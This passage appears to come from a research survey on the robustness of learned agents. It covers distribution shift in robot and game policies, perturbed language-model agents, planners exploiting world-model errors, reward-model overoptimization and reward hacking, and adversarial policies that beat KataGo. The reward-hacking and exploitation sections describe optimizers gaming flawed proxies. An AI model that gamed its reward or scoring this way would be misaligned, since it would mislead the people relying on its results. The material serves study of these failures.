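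The comparison has limits. The attack minimized the size of the change rather than the score, so a stronger attack might have done more damage. Korkmaz also used different settings for each game. And the policies had probably never received a frame that was shifted as a whole, because fixed parts of the screen such as the score display stay in place even in the games where the scenery scrolls. A policy trained on shifted frames would probably do better.

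Korkmaz then tested policies trained to resist adversarial changes. These policies failed almost completely over a range of brightness settings that hardly affected ordinary policies. A second comparison, on BankHeist and Pong, gave mixed results. Every change except blur lowered every policy's score by at least 88%. On BankHeist, blur lowered the ordinary policy's score by 98.3%, but it lowered the score of one of the two adversarially trained policies by only 0.3%.

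Korkmaz argues that adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to a frame, so training against them does little to protect against changes in broad features such as overall brightness. This fits the failures under brightness changes and perhaps the success with blur, which affects fine detail. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes the work as showing that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalize, but that summary is too broad, given the result for blur.

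### Robots in changed scenes

A vision-language-action model is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Many such models succeed on more than 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm handles household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of these tasks by changing one of seven conditions:

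- The camera moves up to twice as far away, moves around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- The robot arm starts in a different position.
- A language model rewrites the instruction.
- The lighting changes in colour, direction or shadows.
- The walls or work surface have a different texture.
- The camera image contains noise or blur.
- The target object is in a different place, or extra objects surround it.

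The table gives success rates in percent for two older and three newer models. The rates were collected in *Flex-π* (2026), which introduces the fourth model.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Flex-π | Qwen-RobotManip-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 94.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 76.0 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| Arm position | 6.0 | 31.9 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 83.9 |
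| Instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| Noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| All variants together | 53.6 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

The figures for π0.5 and Flex-π are corrected for a flaw in the released test. The software added stray labels from file names, such as camera identifiers, to instructions that should have stayed the same. This flaw also affects the instructions in the other six categories, and *ELMO* (2026) describes the same problem. Some of the loss attributed to a moved camera in the other columns may therefore come from altered text.

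Models with similar scores on the original tasks can fail in very different conditions. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model loses at most 1.6 points to noise, background or lighting changes, but 78.8 points to camera changes. *Leap-VLA* (2026), by contrast, reports more success after camera changes (77.2%) than after lighting changes (53.5%). Camera changes are a more common weakness than lighting changes. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds on 94.9% of the lighting variants but only 65.7% of the camera variants. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) falls from 98.2% on the original tasks to 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

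Training on varied scenes removes much of this weakness. It raised success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT, and from 58.1% to 95.4% for the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026). But the same training helped the OpenVLA-OFT model much less with changed arm positions, raising success only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After such training, the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reached 97.9% success under camera changes but 71.0% with changed arm positions.

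OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions partly because it largely ignored them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, the model's success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot often still reached for the original object. The model had learned which movement went with each scene.

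These success rates don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen, because Fei and colleagues chose the changes and balanced the categories to make a useful test, not to match how often cameras move or lights change. Tests on physical robots in *Flex-π* found smaller losses in some cases. With unfamiliar objects or conditions, π0.5 lost less than 8% of its score on two tasks with rigid objects, but 26% when it had to zip up an unfamiliar soft bag.

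### Language-model agents with faulty information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as agents on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires many steps with ordinary software. They altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure, the information carried over from earlier work, or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error. Another language model checked that every task could still be solved.

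The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative loss of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% and 23.6%. Stronger models have appeared since, and more capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was too weak to be statistically reliable with ten models. Individual models' scores are also uncertain because each model ran every unaltered task only once. With 25 tasks and a success rate of 25%, the standard error is about 9 points. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), an earlier test of tool-using agents, found a similar average loss of 20.8%.

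Many of these alterations change what the agent should do. If the request omits a necessary number, the agent should ask for it, so failing on that request doesn't show that the agent treats equivalent inputs differently. Adding irrelevant information comes closer to testing stability, because the correct solution stays the same. Among the five models with detailed scores, this was the most damaging type of alteration on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging.

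The agents rarely noticed that anything was wrong. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, its written reasoning showed no doubt about any value or conclusion. In 13, it accepted a false value and used it in later steps. An agent like this would need an external familiarity check, because its own reasoning would seldom lead it to request one.

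### How mistakes spread and how feedback corrects them

An agent's mistake can change all of its later inputs. If a robot knocks over a cup, the next scene may be unlike anything in its training, which makes another mistake more likely. Suppose an agent performs a task of T steps, errs with a small probability p at each step, and never recovers. An error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about pT²/2 when pT is small. With p = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is about 50. If the agent instead recovers within k steps, the expected number is about pTk, or 0.5 for k = 5.

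Robot policies can be trained to recover from mistakes. In one *Flex-π* experiment, a robot had to repair its own gripper in eight stages. The researchers let an earlier policy attempt the task and recorded human corrections wherever it failed. These corrections cover situations caused by a policy's own mistakes, which are missing from flawless demonstrations. Small risks also accumulate over the eight stages, since a policy that completes each stage with a probability of 90% completes all eight only 43% of the time. After training on the same data, Flex-π finished more than half of its 20 attempts, another model finished one, and π0.5 finished none.

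Feedback helps only if new observations reveal the mistake. Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera of three robot models that also used a wrist camera. The models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time, but almost never succeeded when both cameras were blacked out. The wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper and the object, which probably lets the robot correct its aim as it approaches. The delay between observations also matters. The physical robots in *Flex-π* carried out 32 movements before planning again, so a bad plan could run for about one second at the speed of the demonstrations.

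Some mistakes give an agent no useful sign that anything is wrong. In a separate analysis of one model, Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. The comparison is rough because each group contained only about 20 alterations and the groups covered different tasks. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message.

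Errors in neighboring frames are unlikely to be independent, because the frames share the same scene, camera and lighting. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of frames and a car uses the majority classification from the last 15. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than once in a trillion times. If the network instead misclassifies every frame in 1% of scenes and no others, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same as for a single frame.

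Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-P to measure how often a network's answer changes between slightly different images. The dataset contains sequences of more than 30 frames, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. Frequent changes show that the network is unstable, but a network whose answer rarely changes may still be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer for every frame. A moved camera or a false document can cause this kind of lasting error in an agent because it affects every step.

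Feedback cannot correct an irreversible action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that approves a forbidden refund because of an outdated policy document. Success rates do not separate recoverable errors from irreversible ones. An attempt counts as a success even if the robot fumbled and recovered, and dropping a spoon counts as the same failure as breaking a window. A robot that succeeds on 91% of LIBERO-Plus variants could therefore be quite safe or very dangerous.

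Plaut and colleagues' agent has some protection against one error leading to others. If a mistake puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, the familiarity check makes it ask the mentor. But the check has to catch an irreversible mistake before the agent acts.

### Whether resistance to attacks carries over

Adversarial robustness does not reliably predict robustness to natural changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defense made a network's answers change substantially less under common perturbations, even though attackers had found a way around it. Korkmaz's adversarially trained policies sometimes handled blur better than ordinary policies did, but they handled changes in brightness much worse. Ford and colleagues found that training on random noise helped with noise but hurt with fog. Robustness seems to carry over when the natural change resembles the changes used in training.

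None of these studies measured the correlation across a large set of networks, but their published scores allow a few smaller calculations. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| What the two lists rank | The two conditions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz's five games | Loss from the attack and loss from the shift | 0.90 |
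| Ten robot models tested by Fei and colleagues | Success with image noise and with camera changes | 0.79 |
| The same ten robot models | Success with camera changes and with changed arm positions | −0.12 |
| Ten language models tested by Xu and colleagues | Relative loss on APEX-Agents and on Toolathlon | 0.05 |

Only the first row compares an attack with a natural change. Policies were fragile to both in mostly the same games, but this doesn't test whether making a policy resist attacks also protects it from natural changes. The other rows suggest that robustness to one natural change may or may not predict robustness to another. All four calculations use small samples, and several of the robot models are versions of one another.

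Natural failures provide different evidence from adversarial examples. When a robot fails because someone moved its camera halfway around the table, the new image differs from the old one almost everywhere. This is a failure to generalize to distant inputs, which Szegedy and colleagues distinguished from local generalization. Failures on a frame shifted by one pixel or a mildly blurred photograph bear more directly on their 2013 claim about local generalization, because a person would give the same answer for the original and the altered image.

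For an agent that is not under attack, larger changes are probably more dangerous because they happen often and can affect every step. They are also easier to detect in principle. Moving the camera makes nearly every pixel differ greatly from the recorded frames, so a check based on pixel distance would make the agent ask for help. Detection is harder when the input looks familiar but the right action has changed, such as when a robot is asked for tomato sauce in a scene where it has always fetched soup.

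## When search takes the place of an adversary

An agent can find misleading inputs itself, even if nobody tries to fool it. Many agents generate a large number of possible actions or plans, score each one with a network, and carry out the highest-scoring one. This selects for good options, but also for options that the network overrates.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 options is harmful, and the network scores harmful options above all harmless ones. An agent that picks an option at random has a 0.01% chance of picking a harmful one. An agent that scores 10,000 independent options and picks the highest-scoring one will pick a harmful option if there is one in the set. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, even though the network is equally accurate in both cases.

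More search also finds better harmless options, but with diminishing returns. In the table, the values of harmless options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the network scores them correctly, and a harmful option has a value of −100.

| Options compared | Average value of the best harmless option | Chance of picking a harmful option | Average value of the agent's choice |
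|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.5% | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 63% | −62 |

The decline in the table comes from rare, large errors at the top of the ranking. Other scoring errors need not cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks them correctly. If the errors are independent of the true values and both are normally distributed, a higher score still means a higher true value on average. If the errors also vary as much as the true values, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the average true value rises by half as much as the score.

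### Planners that exploit errors in their models

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. A planner searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round of search to test whether longer searches produce better plans.

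The Wall task requires moving through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences and bases the next round on the 30 with the best predicted results. Its plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept improving. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

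Tian and colleagues traced these failures to an error in the training data. In the images, the moving object travels two units per unit of action, but the recorded positions show only one. The model therefore underestimated how far each action would move the object, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's average error on test data looked normal, and scores based on its own predictions couldn't reliably separate the plans that failed from those that worked.

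This failure appeared in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Those seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning helps when mistakes are reversible. With searches of only 10 rounds, the same planner solved 88% of the Wall problems by its second plan.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a maze task with a gradient-based planner. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps but had risen to 23.4 after 90, although the predicted error kept falling. The model identified the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time. When the eight sequences came from its own planner's search, it identified the best only 12% of the time, about the 12.5% expected by chance. A model that helps compare ordinary plans may therefore be useless for comparing plans that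 a search has optimized against it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. The paper proves that in large enough sets of policies, such reversals exist unless the model ranks every pair correctly or rates all policies equally. The theorem doesn't show that the reversals are large or that a planner will find them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which exploitation stays below a chosen tolerance.

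### Over-optimized reward models

A reward model is a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers use it to train language models or to select the best of several answers. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people to measure what happens as optimization increases. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, optimized answers against the smaller models, and recorded the large model's score as the true one.

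They measured optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely an answer is under the optimized system than under the original one. For the best of n answers, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score was approximately

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

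Later work has found the same decline in other settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a list of grading criteria. On a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. *APLOT* (2025) reports that several reward models stopped improving a language model's answers, or made them worse, beyond a KL divergence of 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of only about 19 answers. A reward model designed to be more robust kept improving the answers throughout the tested range.

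Moderate search can also be safe. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that, for image generators, accuracy over 398 prompts was still rising when a network chose the best of 32 images. The only exception was a group of prompts about new objects, where accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 percentage points lower at 32.

The amount of training data limits how much optimization can help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the achievable gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of roughly ln(pM), whichever is smaller. M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of answers worth comparing therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to M.

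They tested the predicted effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The best true score was close to linear in √(ln M), although a line in ln M fitted nearly as well in some cases. Over this range, √(ln M) grows by only 40%, so 500 times as much data allows only a modest increase in useful optimization.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also search for errors using only ordinary actions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could only place stones or pass. Its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

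The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent itself loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then won almost no games, but further training made that opponent effective again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. The first defense alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. In the table, "search" is the number of visits per move in the program's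 look-ahead search, and all the opponents capture rings.

| Program | Defense | Search | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
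| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder but did not prevent them. After the nine rounds, a separately trained opponent won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when the program used 4,096. Another opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a trick that did not involve rings.

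Unlike imperceptible changes to a photograph, these attacks are visible, and a novice can learn to defend against the ring. A human expert learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, so the attack doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves. KataGo misjudges a whole family of positions, and a network can be stable across similar positions while being wrong about all of them. The weakness is therefore better evidence of a failure to generalize to unfamiliar positions than of a failure of local generalization.

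KataGo's failure rate in ordinary games would have given almost no warning of the weakness, because good players have little reason to create these positions. Setting up the ring takes moves that would lose against a competent opponent. KataGo learned by playing itself, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

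More search made KataGo harder to beat but made the planners on the Wall task worse. This is probably because KataGo looks ahead using the exact rules of Go, so a deeper search can reveal the capture, while the Wall planner uses the same faulty model that it exploits.

### Ways to limit the damage

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the Wall task.

| Change to the planner or model | Problems solved by the final plan |
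|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keeping each action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Checking actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Retraining the model on corrected data | 82% |

Stopping early is simple, but someone has to measure true outcomes to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, without improving the true score at a given divergence. An agent that never observes payoffs, like the one in Plaut and colleagues' model, can't find the stopping point by itself.

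Staying near familiar actions keeps the search where the model's predictions are more reliable. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded action sequences to propose plans for a given goal. Selecting the best of 100 proposals, with no further optimization, gave a true error of 20.2, compared with 22.8 at best for the gradient search. In a smaller test, the model ranked recorded actions from similar situations more accurately than it ranked the proposals, but its choices among them led to larger errors because those actions weren't chosen for the goal. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that sampling plans near the usual policy's action reduces exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

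Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of options the model is uncertain about. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a pessimistic method can succeed where ordinary reward learning fails, if the data cover the relevant options well enough. One common measure of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. If five networks each independently overrate 1 option in 10,000, all five overrate the same option only once in 10²⁰. But if they learned the same error from the same data, their scores don't differ, and the penalty doesn't correct the error. Aouad and colleagues also cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking (the exploitation of a flawed reward) but don't eliminate it.

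The check that reached 76% uses a second network to estimate which actions would connect the predicted states. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match those estimates. The check didn't significantly help planners that already worked reliably, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

Retraining can correct the model itself if it is acceptable for the agent to fail first. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner exploited a model that predicted a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. Retraining the model on the planner's attempts, including failures, and then retraining the planner raised the success rate on the harder goals from 83.4% to 88.6%. For a second model, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

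### Selection and σ-smooth inputs

Assuming σ-smooth inputs limits how often an agent meets a rare region, but selection weakens that limit. Suppose an agent draws N options independently from a baseline distribution and picks one. If a harmful region has baseline probability q, the chance that any of them lies in it is at most Nq, so the selected option is σ-smooth with σ = 1/N. With q = 10⁻⁸, a million random choices include 0.01 harmful ones on average. If each choice is the best of 10,000 options, the upper bound on that average is 100.

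Repeated search can make σ far smaller. The Wall planner keeps the best tenth of its samples in each round. In an idealized version, where each round samples only from the best tenth of the previous round's distribution, σ is 10⁻³⁰ after 30 rounds, although the planner has scored only 9,000 sequences. A gradient search can end at a single point, and if the baseline is continuous, no positive σ works for that point.

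A limit on KL divergence constrains only an average, so it doesn't replace σ-smoothness. Suppose a harmful region has a baseline probability of 0.01%, and an optimized policy enters it 1% of the time but otherwise follows the baseline. The KL divergence is only 0.036, even though harm is 100 times as likely.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, σ-smoothness applies to the situations an agent meets, so searching over actions violates it only if the chosen actions lead the agent into a narrow set of situations. An exact familiarity check still limits the loss at each step to Lε, however the default learner finds its proposals. A learned check is less safe if the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. If each dangerous plan has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, an agent that tries up to 1,000 of them gets one accepted about 63% of the time. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids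 these repeated attempts because the agent asks the mentor as soon as the check rejects its first proposal.
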